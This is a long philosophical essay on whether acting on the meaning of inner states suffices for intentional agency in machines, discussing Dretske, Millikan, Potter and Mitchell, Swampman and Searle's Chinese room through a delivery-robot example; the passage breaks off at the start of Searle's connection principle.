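# Is acting on meaning enough for intentional agency in autonomous systems?

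## What the question asks

Intentional agency is the capacity to do things on purpose. Philosophers usually explain it in terms of states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), for example, defines an intentional agent as one that can act in a goal-directed manner on the basis of such states. People have long disputed whether a machine could be an intentional agent. One proposal for settling the dispute is that a system is an intentional agent when the meaning of its inner states, and not only their physical or symbolic form, drives what it does.

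A delivery robot is carrying a parcel across a town when it comes to a river and a sign with the words "Bridge closed". Its camera records the sign, its software changes the route, and the robot crosses by another bridge upstream. A minute later, a human courier on a bicycle reaches the sign and makes the same detour. She acts on what the sign means. She reads it, comes to believe that the bridge is closed, and rides to the next one because she still intends to deliver her parcel. A bystander would see no difference between the two detours. Whether the robot also acts on what the sign means depends on what it is for a state to mean something and what it is for a meaning to drive behaviour.

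### Aboutness and content

Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about, represent or stand for things, properties and states of affairs. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, treats "aboutness" as the nearest synonym and shows that it applies widely, to a belief about the weather in a city, the lines on a street map and the needle of a fuel gauge. Modern discussion goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who claimed in 1874 that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that nothing physical does.

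The content of a state is what it represents. The content of the courier's belief is that the bridge is closed, so the belief is true if the bridge is closed and false if it has reopened. Her desire to be home by six also has a content, though desires are fulfilled or unfulfilled rather than true or false. Content differs from reference, which is the thing a word or thought picks out. As Speaks points out, the name "Zeus" has a content but picks out nothing, and two expressions can pick out the same thing but differ in content. For example, "the bridge by the mill" and "the bridge the council closed" may pick out the same bridge, but a courier who doesn't know this may ride to the mill expecting to cross.

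The sign at the river is an obvious difficulty for Brentano's claim, because it is about the bridge but is only a sheet of painted metal. The usual reply is that signs get their aboutness from minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the aboutness of signposts, pictures and words seems to derive from the mind that produces them, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *intentionality as the mark of the mental* says the same of the sentences in a book, which depend on an author and readers. On one well-developed account, which Speaks summarises, words mean what they do because speakers use them with the intention of producing certain beliefs in an audience that recognises that intention. Critics object that people also use language in private thought, where there is no audience. Most philosophers nonetheless accept that the aboutness of language comes in some way from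 that of minds.

Original aboutness, by contrast, does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The courier's belief would be about the bridge even if nobody ever wondered what she believed. Definitions vary somewhat. For Speaks, aboutness is original when other cases of aboutness do not explain it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, also requires the state to have meaning for the subject that is in it. He contrasts this with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading seems to be about the temperature, but only because people designed the device and know how to read it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake.

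The robot could meet one definition but not the other. A purely physical history that connects one of its inner states with bridges might satisfy the definition in Speaks. It would not satisfy Keshet's unless the robot were also a subject for whom things have meaning, and much of the dispute is about whether it is. The less demanding definition is therefore the better place to start.

### Intentions and intentional action

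"Intention" and "intentionality" are often confused because they look like forms of one word. Intentionality is aboutness, and an intention is one of several types of mental state that have it. An intention to deliver a parcel is about a future delivery, but Speaks notes that intentions are no more essential to aboutness than beliefs or judgements are. For example, a courier's belief that a bridge is closed is about the bridge, but it is not an intention to do anything.

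An intention adds commitment. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adopts the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 definition of intention as "choice with commitment". It distinguishes intending from wanting, since people often intend to exercise without wanting to. According to the primer, an agent with an intention must work out how to bring about the outcome, keeps track of whether its attempts succeed, and believes that the outcome is possible. The agent need not intend every side effect that it expects. The courier fits this description. The closed bridge is a problem for her because she has not given up the delivery, she will check the house number when she arrives, and she expects the detour to tire her without intending to be tired.

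An intentional action is something an agent does for a reason or purpose, as opposed to something that happens to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* contrasts an involuntary blink with a wink meant to catch someone's eye. The eyelid may move in the same way in both, but the wink is an action because mental states such as intentions directly cause it. Judgements of moral responsibility depend on the same distinction. An intentional action doesn't require conscious deliberation beforehand. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, reports the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that an agent acts on reasons it has, and adds that the agent need not weigh them first, so long as it could use them to justify the action if it became aware of them. The courier could therefore have turned upstream intentionally while thinking about something else.

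These accounts take the human case as their model, and Pacherie (2026) warns that this starting point makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. A robot that falls short of the courier might still do more than a falling stone. The claim at issue, though, concerns intentional agency in the full sense, and it has two parts, one of which could be true without the other. A system might have states that are truly about bridges and never do anything on purpose.

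### Symbol processing

A program for handling the sign could be as short as this:

1. Read the characters on the sign into TEXT.
2. If TEXT is "BRIDGE CLOSED", set B to 0.
3. If B is 0, delete link 14 from the map.
4. Find the shortest path to the address along the links that remain.

Every line operates only on the form of the symbols. Line 2 compares one string of characters with another, and the result is the same whatever the characters stand for. If an engineer replaced "BRIDGE CLOSED" with "XQ7" in both the program and the sign, the robot would make the same detour. Nothing in the four lines connects link 14 with the physical bridge, either. The programmer knows which bridge it is, but the program runs without that information. Philosophers call operations of this kind symbol processing, or syntax. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, is the best-known argument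 that no amount of symbol processing is enough for understanding.

### Two senses of acting on meaning

Even the four-line robot acts on meaning in a weak sense, because a state that has a meaning is among the causes of its behaviour. B = 0 means, at least to the programmer, that the bridge is closed, and it helps cause the detour. In the strong sense, the state must cause the behaviour because of what it means.

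The American philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated the gap with a soprano whose voice shatters a glass on a high note. Her sung words have a meaning, but the meaning does not shatter the glass. *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, which quotes the example from his 1988 book, explains that the same sounds would have broken the glass if they had meant nothing. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, in which a language model plans, keeps records and acts, have beliefs and desires, partly because the sentences in their memory can be true or false and directly shape what they do. Those two points alone establish only the weak sense, since the soprano's words can also be true or false and her singing them breaks the glass.

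PhilPapers' *externalism and mental causation* gives a case in which content seems to matter. Someone believes that the water in a bucket is frozen and puts the bucket over a fire. The belief has that effect because of its content, since a belief that the water was steaming hot would not have led the person to do this.

There is a rough test for telling the two senses apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of which event caused something from the question of which of the event's properties mattered. A person who slips on a banana peel slips because it is slippery; its being yellow has nothing to do with the fall. For a property to matter, three things must hold at least:

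- without the property, the effect would not have come about;
- with the property, the effect would have come about;
- no other property that merely accompanies it does the real work.

The third condition is the hard one to check with signs. A fire gives off smoke and heat together, so wax melts where there is smoke, although only the heat melts it. The shape of the letters and the meaning of the words also occur together on an ordinary road sign, so the detour alone doesn't show which of them mattered. To find out, one has to vary them separately. If the council put up a sign that read "No way across today", the courier would turn off as before and the four-line robot would drive on to the barrier. A robot with a language model might well turn off too, so changing the wording will not always distinguish a machine from a human.

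Dretske once thought that the strong sense did separate them. In a 1985 lecture, he discussed a dog trained to find marijuana in luggage. A state in the dog's brain means that marijuana is present, and this state makes the tail wag, but its meaning does not explain the wagging. When a person smells marijuana and wags a finger to show it, the meaning itself produces the movement. Dretske drew the same distinction between "the robot and the people it replaces". Beckermann (1989) quotes him in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* ("Understanding Meaning as the Mark of the Mental"), which argues that the distinction fails.

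Beckermann objects with an example in which a sign stays the same but its meaning changes. A dog called Hasso has learned that a bell means food in the kitchen. Then his owner decides to ring the bell only when it is raining. The bell now means something else, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. Beckermann argues that the same is true of people. If the meaning of a symbol could by itself make someone shout "Fire!", that person would have to respond to every natural sign of fire and to every sentence for it in every language. But people respond only to signs whose meaning they have learned. They are moved by the meaning they associate with a sign, whether or not the sign has that meaning, and a dog can make such associations too.

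This objection to Dretske's formulation in the lecture seems right, at least where the sign is a bell or a notice. But the courier turned because of her belief, and we can ask of that belief, as of the soprano's song, whether it had its effect because of what it means. Dretske raised this worry himself in a 1990 passage that *It Is What You Think* quotes. He wrote that an event may have a meaning and affect its surroundings without its meaning doing anything to explain why it has those effects. Some philosophers go further and argue that physical causes leave meaning no causal role.

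### Three steps and a dilemma

The argument that acting on meaning is enough for intentional agency applies the strong sense to inner states and has three steps.

1. The meaning of the system's inner states itself makes a difference to its behaviour.
2. This gives the system original aboutness.
3. This makes its behaviour intentional action.

A critic can accept one of these claims and reject the next. Someone might grant that the meaning of B helps to steer the robot but hold that this meaning belongs to the programmer. Someone else might grant that the meaning is the robot's own but doubt that the robot does anything on purpose, because a thought's content can also make a person blush, and people do not blush on purpose.

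The second step faces a dilemma about whose meaning the robot acts on. Suppose that B is about the bridge in its own right, whatever anybody takes it to be about. Then the robot had original aboutness before it turned off the road, so acting on the meaning cannot be what supplied it. The argument is then circular, and its defender still has to explain how B came to be about a bridge.

Suppose instead that the meaning is borrowed from designers or users. Moisl, in *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning*, reports Searle's view that the meaning of a program's symbols exists only in the heads of its designers. On this view, once the program runs, the symbols are physical tokens that act on one another, and their meaning plays no part in what the machine does. If so, borrowed meaning already fails at the first step. Even if the programmer's meaning has some influence, for instance because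 it explains why the program contains line 3 at all, it is not obvious how a machine comes to own a meaning by being built to follow it. In its summary of Dretske (1986), *Minds, Machines and Meaning* gives the missing condition, which is that symbols are information only if they have relevance for the entity that manipulates them. The courier, who believes the sign that the workmen forgot, is wrong about the bridge. B is also wrong by the programmer's standard, and the question is whether the robot has any standard of its own by which B is wrong.

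The dilemma challenges the claim but does not refute it. A defender may be able to escape the dilemma if a single process both gives a state its meaning and puts that state in control of behaviour. Dretske's lecture sketches such a process. A doorbell means that someone is at the door because the two regularly go together, and a person's exposure to that regularity changes how her nervous system handles the sound. The regularity that constitutes the meaning would then also explain the response, and the meaning would not have to come from a designer. Beckermann replies that Hasso's training with the bell has exactly this structure. That counts against Dretske's distinction between people and dogs, but a defender of the claim can welcome it, since a learning machine might have the structure too.

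Philosophers take four positions on these steps. Defenders of the claim accept all three, usually with a condition on where the meaning came from. Those who tie original aboutness to consciousness reject the second step, because they hold that a system that experiences nothing has only borrowed meaning, however well it behaves. Those who tie original aboutness to self-maintenance also reject the second step, because they hold that nothing can matter to a system unless its own activity keeps it in existence. Followers of Daniel Dennett reject the contrast between original and borrowed aboutness on which the second step rests. They still reach the conclusion of the third step, because they count a system as an agent when beliefs and desires best explain what it does.

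## The case that acting on meaning is enough

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske described a single process that gives a state both its meaning and its control of behaviour. He returned to the problem in "Does Meaning Matter?" (1990). He wanted to reconcile two explanations of a trip to the kitchen. A biologist would explain it by nerve impulses and contracting muscles. Dretske would say that he was thirsty and thought there was still a beer in the fridge. In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) reconstruct his account and quote his reason for keeping the second explanation, which is that giving it up would mean giving up a conception of ourselves as agents.

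### How a tone comes to mean food

A rat is in a cage with a lever and a loudspeaker. A feeder drops a pellet if the rat presses the lever while a tone is sounding, but not if it presses in silence. Lockery and Stich use a light in their version, but a tone works the same way.

Dretske begins with indication. One condition indicates another if the two reliably go together, as an unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew fast in its fifth year. Indication requires no mind, and one condition can indicate several things. In a dry region, the same ring also indicates that a lot of rain fell that year. On the rat's first day, the tone already triggers a brain state, C. C indicates that the tone is sounding and, because of the way the feeder works, that a press will bring food. But C does nothing yet to move the paw, and the rat ignores the lever.

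Then the rat happens to press the lever during a tone and gets a pellet. As this keeps happening, C gradually gains control of the pressing movement, which Dretske calls M, because of what C indicates. The rat's other inner states at the time don't gain this control. One of them, for example, responds to the smell of its bedding, which is there whether or not pressing brings a pellet.

On Dretske's account, C thereby acquires the function of indicating that food is available. He reserves the word "representation" for states that have such a function. Anything that has a function can fail to perform it. Suppose the feeder jams one morning. The tone sounds, C occurs and the rat presses, but no pellet drops. C is wrong, because it has represented food as available when there was none. C could not have been wrong on the first day, because it did not yet have a function.

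The content now helps to explain the behaviour. The rat presses when it hears the tone because C controls its paw, and C controls its paw because C indicated food. Dretske holds that C acquires a genuine meaning "at the very moment when" the fact that it indicates food begins to explain what it does. This is his answer to the dilemma about whose meaning a system acts on. Nobody assigned C its meaning, and C had no meaning of the kind that allows for error until it helped produce the rat's behaviour. He counts the result as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief", drawing on the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong's idea that a belief is a map by which we steer.

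This account is open to an objection about timing. C came to control the behavior because it indicated food, and it acquired the function of indicating food only when it gained that control. Strictly speaking, then, the indication explains C's connection to the behavior, and the content that depends on the function does not. Dretske could answer that the content is the same indication, which has now become C's function, and that reward goes on maintaining the connection after C has acquired that function, since a rat that no longer gets pellets eventually stops pressing.

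Some neurobiology fits this picture. Lockery and Stich compare it with experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. The slug has more than twenty sensory neurons for the siphon, and each can serve as an indicator of touch in a particular region. When researchers paired activity in one of these neurons with a shock to the tail, the gill responded more strongly to that neuron but not to an unpaired one. The training strengthened an existing connection rather than creating a new one. That is enough for Dretske, who requires only that what a neuron indicates explains why its connection was the one strengthened.

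It is harder to say exactly what C represents. Lockery and Stich discuss a bird that has learned to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul because they store a noxious substance from the milkweed they eat. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but are harmless, as is the occasional monarch. The inner state that makes the bird turn away indicates noxious monarchs, all monarchs, and anything that looks like one. By Dretske's reasoning it represents noxious monarchs, because those are the ones the bird learned from. Lockery and Stich find this too narrow. A rat that gets food on only some of the tones still presses at all of them, which makes sense only if it has learned about the tone in general. But if a state represents everything that triggers it, a bird that avoids a viceroy has made no mistake, and error becomes impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories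 of Mental Content* traces the best-known version of this difficulty, the "disjunction problem", to the philosopher Jerry Fodor in 1984. He asked what makes a symbol stand for dogs, rather than for dogs or blows to the head, if both can cause it.

The difficulty counts against crediting rats with beliefs as precise as those of the courier, who can believe that the council closed a bridge without believing that it closed the one by the mill. But the difficulty does not rule out rats having states with less precise contents, and Lockery and Stich accept that Dretske has found a notion of representation that could be useful in animal psychology.

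### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske distinguishes a triggering cause, the event that sets a process off now, from a structuring cause, an earlier event or condition that explains why this trigger has this result. In an example from Lockery and Stich, a thermostat opens a garage door on a warm day. The rising temperature is the triggering cause. It bends a metal strip in the thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. This doesn't explain why the thermostat runs the garage door instead of the furnace. Perhaps someone set it up that way to cool the house, to let the dog out, or because they thought it would be funny. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske gives the example of a computer mouse, where moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

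For the rat, the tone is the triggering cause and the training is the structuring cause. Dretske places meaning in the structuring cause, relying on his view that behaviour is the whole process in which an inner state (C) causes a movement (M), and that the movement is only the visible product. If an experimenter pushes the rat's paw down onto the lever, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything. Explaining behaviour therefore means explaining why C causes M, and the explanation has to mention what C indicated.

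The thermostat does not qualify, even though its strip bends with the temperature and an engineer connected it to a switch for that reason. What the strip indicates explains its connection to the switch only by way of the engineer's beliefs and goals, and beliefs and goals are what Dretske set out to explain. In the rat, reward can strengthen C's connection to the paw without anyone knowing what C indicates, or even that C exists. The experimenter changed the rat's surroundings by arranging for food to follow the tone, but the rat's own learning made the connection. A rat in a barn could likewise learn that the rattle of a bucket means grain.

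### How selection sets a standard

Dretske relied on learning because he wanted meaning to explain what an individual does. Some moths are born with a reflex that makes them dive when they hear a bat. Natural selection explains why there are moths with this reflex, but Dretske doubted that it explains why any particular moth has it. Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher and author of *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), builds her account on selection instead. A thing's function, in her sense, is whatever its predecessors did that explains why more of them were produced. A malformed heart that has never pumped blood still has the function of pumping it.

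Functions of this kind also determine when a signal is correct. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. According to Millikan, the slap means danger because diving has helped beavers only when danger was near. A slap at a drifting log is therefore a false alarm. The signal need not be reliable. Even if most slaps were false alarms, diving might still help beavers survive, and the slap would still mean danger. Dretske, by contrast, starts from indication, so he needs the state to occur reliably with the condition it indicates, at least while the animal is learning.

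Millikan's account also covers states that no ancestor had. No earlier rat had this rat's C, but selection favoured a mechanism that connects useful inner states to useful movements, and C derives its function from that mechanism. The courier's belief about the bridge could get its standard of correctness in a similar way.

### Reasons and the whole organism

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, combine selection and learning and draw a bolder conclusion. Kevin Mitchell is a geneticist and neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, and Henry Potter was his doctoral student. They start from the fact that a pattern of activity in one group of neurons has an effect only if another group responds to it. Which pattern comes to stand for a given thing is often arbitrary, so the pattern's physical character does not explain the response. They argue that the response occurs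 because the pattern went together with something in the world and responding to it helped the animal or its ancestors survive. Neural patterns therefore have causal power "solely by virtue of what they mean" to the organism. They contend that a system driven by meaning in this way thereby has the kind of reasons that agency requires, and that most of these reasons will not be conscious. Their view comes very close to the claim that acting on meaning is enough.

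In *Beyond Mechanism*, Potter and Mitchell (2025) direct the argument at neuroscientists who can produce behaviour in an animal by switching on selected neurons with light. They say such experiments identify only a triggering cause. Whether a neuron fires in response to its inputs also depends on what the neuroscientist Peter Tse calls its criteria, which lie in its current state and the strengths of its connections. Evolution and experience have shaped these criteria. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of meaning. In the first, the meaning lies in the response itself, as when a lamprey swims away from a large looming shadow and towards a small moving object. More complex animals also have states that represent how things are without determining a response, so other parts of the brain can use the information in different ways.

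The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, a discussion of the 2025 paper, describes an experiment that bears on the difference between form and meaning. An animal learns that a tone signals reward and approaches when it hears the tone. The experimenters then make the tone signal punishment, and the animal learns to stay away. The auditory cortex still sends on the same signal, but the orbitofrontal cortex treats it differently. The animal's behaviour changes with the tone's learned meaning, even though the sound stays the same. Beckermann's dog Hasso, who ran to the kitchen although the bell now meant rain, had not yet learned the new meaning.

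A critic can reply that the animal's connections have changed too, and that the connections alone explain what it does. Potter and Mitchell would not see this as a rival explanation, because they hold that the meaning of a state is spread through the connections that store what the animal knows. In The Transmitter, Mitchell goes further and says that the meaning of a pattern "just is the causal effects it has in the system". This is a mistake, because if a pattern meant whatever it caused, no animal could ever respond to one wrongly, and the pattern's meaning could not explain its effects. The 2022 version is better because it treats meaning as fixed by history.

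Meaning is also only part of that framework. Potter and Mitchell set out eight criteria for agent causation, by which they mean the power of a whole system, and not just its parts or its surroundings, to cause what it does:

1. Thermodynamic autonomy. A boundary such as a cell membrane separates the system from its surroundings, and the system works to stay out of equilibrium with them.
2. Persistence. The system lasts long enough to have effects. A rock lasts because it is hard, whereas an organism lasts by constantly renewing itself.
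3. Endogenous activity. The system starts some of its behaviour from within, and outside events influence this activity without dictating it.
4. Holistic integration. The parts affect one another so much that no single part determines what the system does. Even a bacterium's movement towards food depends on the state of its metabolism.
5. Low-level indeterminacy. The physical details at one moment do not completely fix what happens next.
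6. Multiple realisability. Many different low-level states make up the same higher-level pattern, and the behaviour depends on the pattern.
7. Historicity. Selection and learning have shaped the system's structure and given its states their meaning.
8. Agent-level normativity. Things are good or bad for the system as a whole and not for its separate parts.

Potter and Mitchell hold that each of their eight criteria is necessary and that only the full set justifies talk of agent causation. They do not claim that the list is final, and they allow that things other than organisms could meet it. They also treat the criteria as matters of degree. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, makes a similar point about agency using the example of two bread thieves, one who steals for fun and one who steals to feed a family. Both exercise some agency, but the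 second has less control over the situation.

Even Potter and Mitchell do not treat meaning alone as enough. If meaningful states drive a system, someone could still say that its beliefs and desires do all the causing and that the system is merely where they occur. Potter and Mitchell answer that neurons do not have beliefs and brains do not have intentions. They say that only an agent can have beliefs and intentions, and that the agent is the whole organism because natural selection acts on the survival of the whole. This answer depends on facts about the organism as well as on what its states mean. Someone who thinks meaning is enough might reply that nothing means anything to a system that fails the other criteria, and Potter and Mitchell do say that the criteria depend on one another. But then agency depends on persistence, activity from within and the other criteria as well as meaning.

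### A network shaped by training

Dretske's steps do not require neurons. An artificial neural network consists of simple units with adjustable connections, which engineers set through a training procedure instead of writing rules like line 3 of the robot's program. The procedure scores the network's output and adjusts each connection slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Suppose the delivery robot runs on such a network and the score depends on how quickly parcels arrive. At first, a state C that responds to closure notices has no steady influence on the steering. But when C occurs, the robot scores better if it turns off than if it drives on to the barrier, so training strengthens the connection from C to turning. C gains control of the steering because it indicates that the bridge ahead is closed.

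By Dretske's reasoning, C then has the function of indicating closed bridges. If the workmen leave the sign up after the bridge reopens, C is wrong by a standard that no programmer wrote, and the engineers may not know that C exists. Training normally shapes the detector as well as its connections, but C still has this function as long as what it indicates explains why it gained control. The trained robot therefore has a much better claim to original aboutness than the four-line robot, whose state B got its role because a programmer understood the sign.

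But the engineers chose the score. A hungry rat wants food whoever runs the experiment, whereas punctual parcels matter to the delivery company and not, in any obvious sense, to the robot. C might therefore be the robot's own counterpart of a belief and still serve a goal that isn't the robot's own. Potter and Mitchell's paper can be read either way on whether this matters. In one passage they tie meaning to a selection process that rewards persistence. In another they tie it to "given selection criteria" and mention persistence and reproduction as the criteria in nature, which leaves room for an engineer's score. Their list as a whole is less favourable to the robot. The robot has a history, and its behaviour depends on patterns more than on the details of its hardware, but it does little to keep itself going, and it is unclear what would be good or bad for it.

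What a network's states represent also depends heavily on what the network was trained to do. If it learned only to predict text, its states came to control its output because of what they indicated about the next word, and showing that they represent bridges takes a further argument. Even if a state represents bridges in its own right, the robot may not be turning off on purpose, since meaning can also cause behaviour that nobody intends.

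### What a history can explain

When the trained rat hears the tone and presses the lever, electrical and chemical activity in its nerves moves its paw. The training that gave C its meaning is already over. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports that many critics therefore thought Dretske's account did not answer their question. He had explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but they wanted to know how meaning contributes to each individual movement.

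Given his definition of behaviour, Dretske can reply that the electrical activity explains why the paw moves now, but not why C leads to pressing rather than freezing. On his view, that second question is the one we ask about behaviour. Potter and Mitchell add that past experience still affects what the rat does today because it has shaped the rat's connections. The connections work like a riverbank, which directs the water without pushing it and counts as a cause because the water would flow differently if the bank had a different shape. Aliya Rumana, a philosopher who takes part in the discussion in The Transmitter, argues that it can mislead to call both a neuron's structure and its activity causes, because the structure explains what the neuron can do, while the activity explains what it actually does.

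The riverbank reply works against anyone who thinks that only the trigger matters. It works less well against the original complaint, because the critics doubted that how the rat's connections came about matters now, not that the connections themselves do. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* offers a different response, arguing that Dretske's metaphysics of behaviour can be extended to make meaning part of the trigger itself.

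### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy. Davidson denied that it would have any thoughts. It could not recognise his friends, for example, because it had never met them.

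If learning or selection is the only source of content, Dretske and Millikan have to agree that Swampman has no beliefs and no reasons. None of his states has ever gained control of a movement because of what it indicated, and none has an evolutionary past. He would also fail the seventh criterion on Potter and Mitchell's list, and so would not count as an agent by that list. Yet if he came to the river and saw the sign "Bridge closed", he would turn upstream just as Davidson would have done. Many people find it incredible that he would do so for no reason.

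Both philosophers accept this result. Dretske later compared Swampman to a car that lightning assembles in a junkyard, including something that looks like a fuel gauge. If the needle stays still as the tank empties, it isn't malfunctioning, because no person or process ever gave it the function of showing the fuel level. Millikan likewise treats "belief" as a historical category like "heart", which a perfect lookalike can fail to belong to. Swampman's lack of content need not be permanent, though. If learning is enough for content, he begins to acquire it as soon as he learns anything.

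Swampman's case does not show that history makes no difference, even though he behaves like Davidson without having one. A match that starts a fire is still its cause, even if lightning could have started the same fire. Similarly, an accident could have produced the rat's connections, but in the actual rat they exist because C indicated food. The comparison supports counting history as a structuring cause, but it gives history no further role once the connections are in place. From then on, Davidson and his copy work in the same way.

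Neural networks provide a more practical version of the Swampman case. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same connections as a trained network. Unlike a copy made by engineers, this network would not have its connections as a result of the original's training. The two networks would give the same output for every input, but on a purely historical account only the trained one would mean anything by its output. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to look for the source of meaning in what a system is or does now.

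## The case that aboutness needs consciousness

Swampman has no history, but he presumably sees the trees, feels the wet ground and hears his own voice as he greets Davidson's friends. Some philosophers think these experiences would be enough to give him thoughts, on the grounds that meaning comes from conscious experience and not from learning or selection. A state is conscious here if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. On this view, if neither the trained network nor its accidental double experiences anything, neither means anything by its output, and more training won't change that unless it also produces experience.

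Searle's Chinese room supports only part of the case that aboutness needs consciousness. It is an argument that running a program is not enough for understanding, but the claim that consciousness supplies what is missing needs separate arguments.

### The man in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) was responding to a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't state this. Schank's program could give the same answer by drawing on stored information about restaurants, and some researchers concluded that it literally understood the story.

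Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to match symbols by their shapes and to choose which symbols to pass out in response to others. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and questions, and the symbols he passes out are answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and people outside see no difference in quality between the two sets of answers. But he understands the English, whereas he produces the Chinese answers only by matching shapes.

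In 1984 Searle put the argument in numbered steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor is enough for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are enough for them.

The room supports the third step, because Searle has all the program's rules and still doesn't know what the symbols mean.

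Searle concludes only that nothing understands solely because it runs the right program. He thinks a machine could certainly think, since our bodies and brains are machines that do. He also thinks an artefact could, if it duplicated whatever in the brain produces understanding. Whether a different chemistry could do this is, for him, an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. The argument therefore leaves open that a delivery robot could understand if its hardware did what brains do.

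Some critics object that a running program is more than form. David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument: recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. But a recipe calls for flour and butter, whereas a program can run on a computer, on a system of water pipes or in Searle's head. Searle can reply that whatever a machine's materials contribute does not come from the program. His critics think that what matters for minds is the pattern of causes, not the materials.

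### Who understands Chinese?

The most common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger".

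This shows that the man doesn't understand Chinese, which nobody had denied, but something in him might still understand it. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve equations that enable us to catch a ball, though most of us could not solve them ourselves. David Cole imagines the people outside asking personal questions, such as what the speaker had for breakfast. The answers in Chinese would not express Searle's memories or opinions. If the same program also answered in Korean, with different memories and a denial of knowing any Chinese, there would be some evidence of two speakers, neither of them Searle.

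Searle objects that the only reason to believe in such speakers is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers prove understanding. He adds that a stomach also fits the description of some program, yet nobody credits it with understanding. Memorising the rules doesn't refute the systems reply, but the systems reply doesn't explain how the whole system comes to mean anything.

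### Putting the room inside a robot

The robot reply is meant to explain aboutness by connecting a computer's symbols to the things they stand for. If the computer controls a robot with a camera, arms and legs, it can fetch a hamburger as well as answer questions about one. This brings the reply close to the claim that acting on meaning is enough.

Searle first notes that anyone who makes this reply concedes that thinking is not only a matter of manipulating symbols, since they also require causal relations with the outside world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. Inside the delivery robot, he would receive a string of digits as the robot approached the river, look it up and send out another, and the robot would turn upstream. He would not see the sign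 or intend to turn. The camera and motors only give him more symbols to match. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves as a result of its wiring and program.

This answer begs the question against someone who thinks the whole system acts on meaning, because that person never claimed that the man inside would understand. Suppose Searle does the calculations by hand for the robot whose network learned to turn off at closure notices. State C is now a set of numbers on his notepad. By Dretske's reasoning, C is about closed bridges because it indicated them and training gave it control of the steering for that reason. Searle's ignorance of this doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter that a single neuron in the rat understands nothing. Moisl assumes that a physical system has original aboutness only if aboutness is a causal factor in its operation. Dretske could accept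 that and say that aboutness is a causal factor in the trained robot.

Searle can't answer the robot reply by memorising the rule book, because the reply also depends on the camera, the wheels, the bridge and the history of training, which remain outside his head. If he used his own eyes and legs to live among Chinese speakers, he would probably come to know what the symbols mean, as Tim Crane argued in *The Mechanical Mind* (1995). Fodor had raised a related objection in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Chinese room, he agreed that running the right program is not enough for beliefs but thought that the right causal connections with the world might be. In his view, Searle had shown only that a connection through a man in the robot's head was the wrong one.

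The same entry describes a giant robot that smashes up much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows his rules. He is not guilty of anything, because he is not the agent. But the robot isn't necessarily an agent either, since a runaway lorry can wreck a street without anyone acting.

Another of Searle's arguments doesn't depend on what the man understands. We credit a lifelike robot with a mind, he says, because we assume that its behaviour comes from mental states like ours. Once we learn that a formal program accounts for all of it, we have no reason to keep assuming this and should regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". But a physiologist could in principle account for the courier's detour by nerve impulses, and this wouldn't make the courier a dummy. Searle therefore needs some further difference between her nerves and the robot's circuits. He says that brains have causal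 powers that produce understanding and programs do not, but this doesn't explain what the powers are. van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, also thinks that sensors and motors are not enough, but looks for the difference in life rather than in consciousness, as Searle did.

### The connection principle

The room alone cannot justify that step, because the 1980 argument was about understanding. Someone could hold that a program creates understanding without experience, or that a robot has the consciousness and desires of a dog but no grasp of language. Searle gave a separate argument in the early 1990s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) offers a simplified version:

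1. Every state that is about something represents it in a particular way, which Searle calls its aspectual shape.
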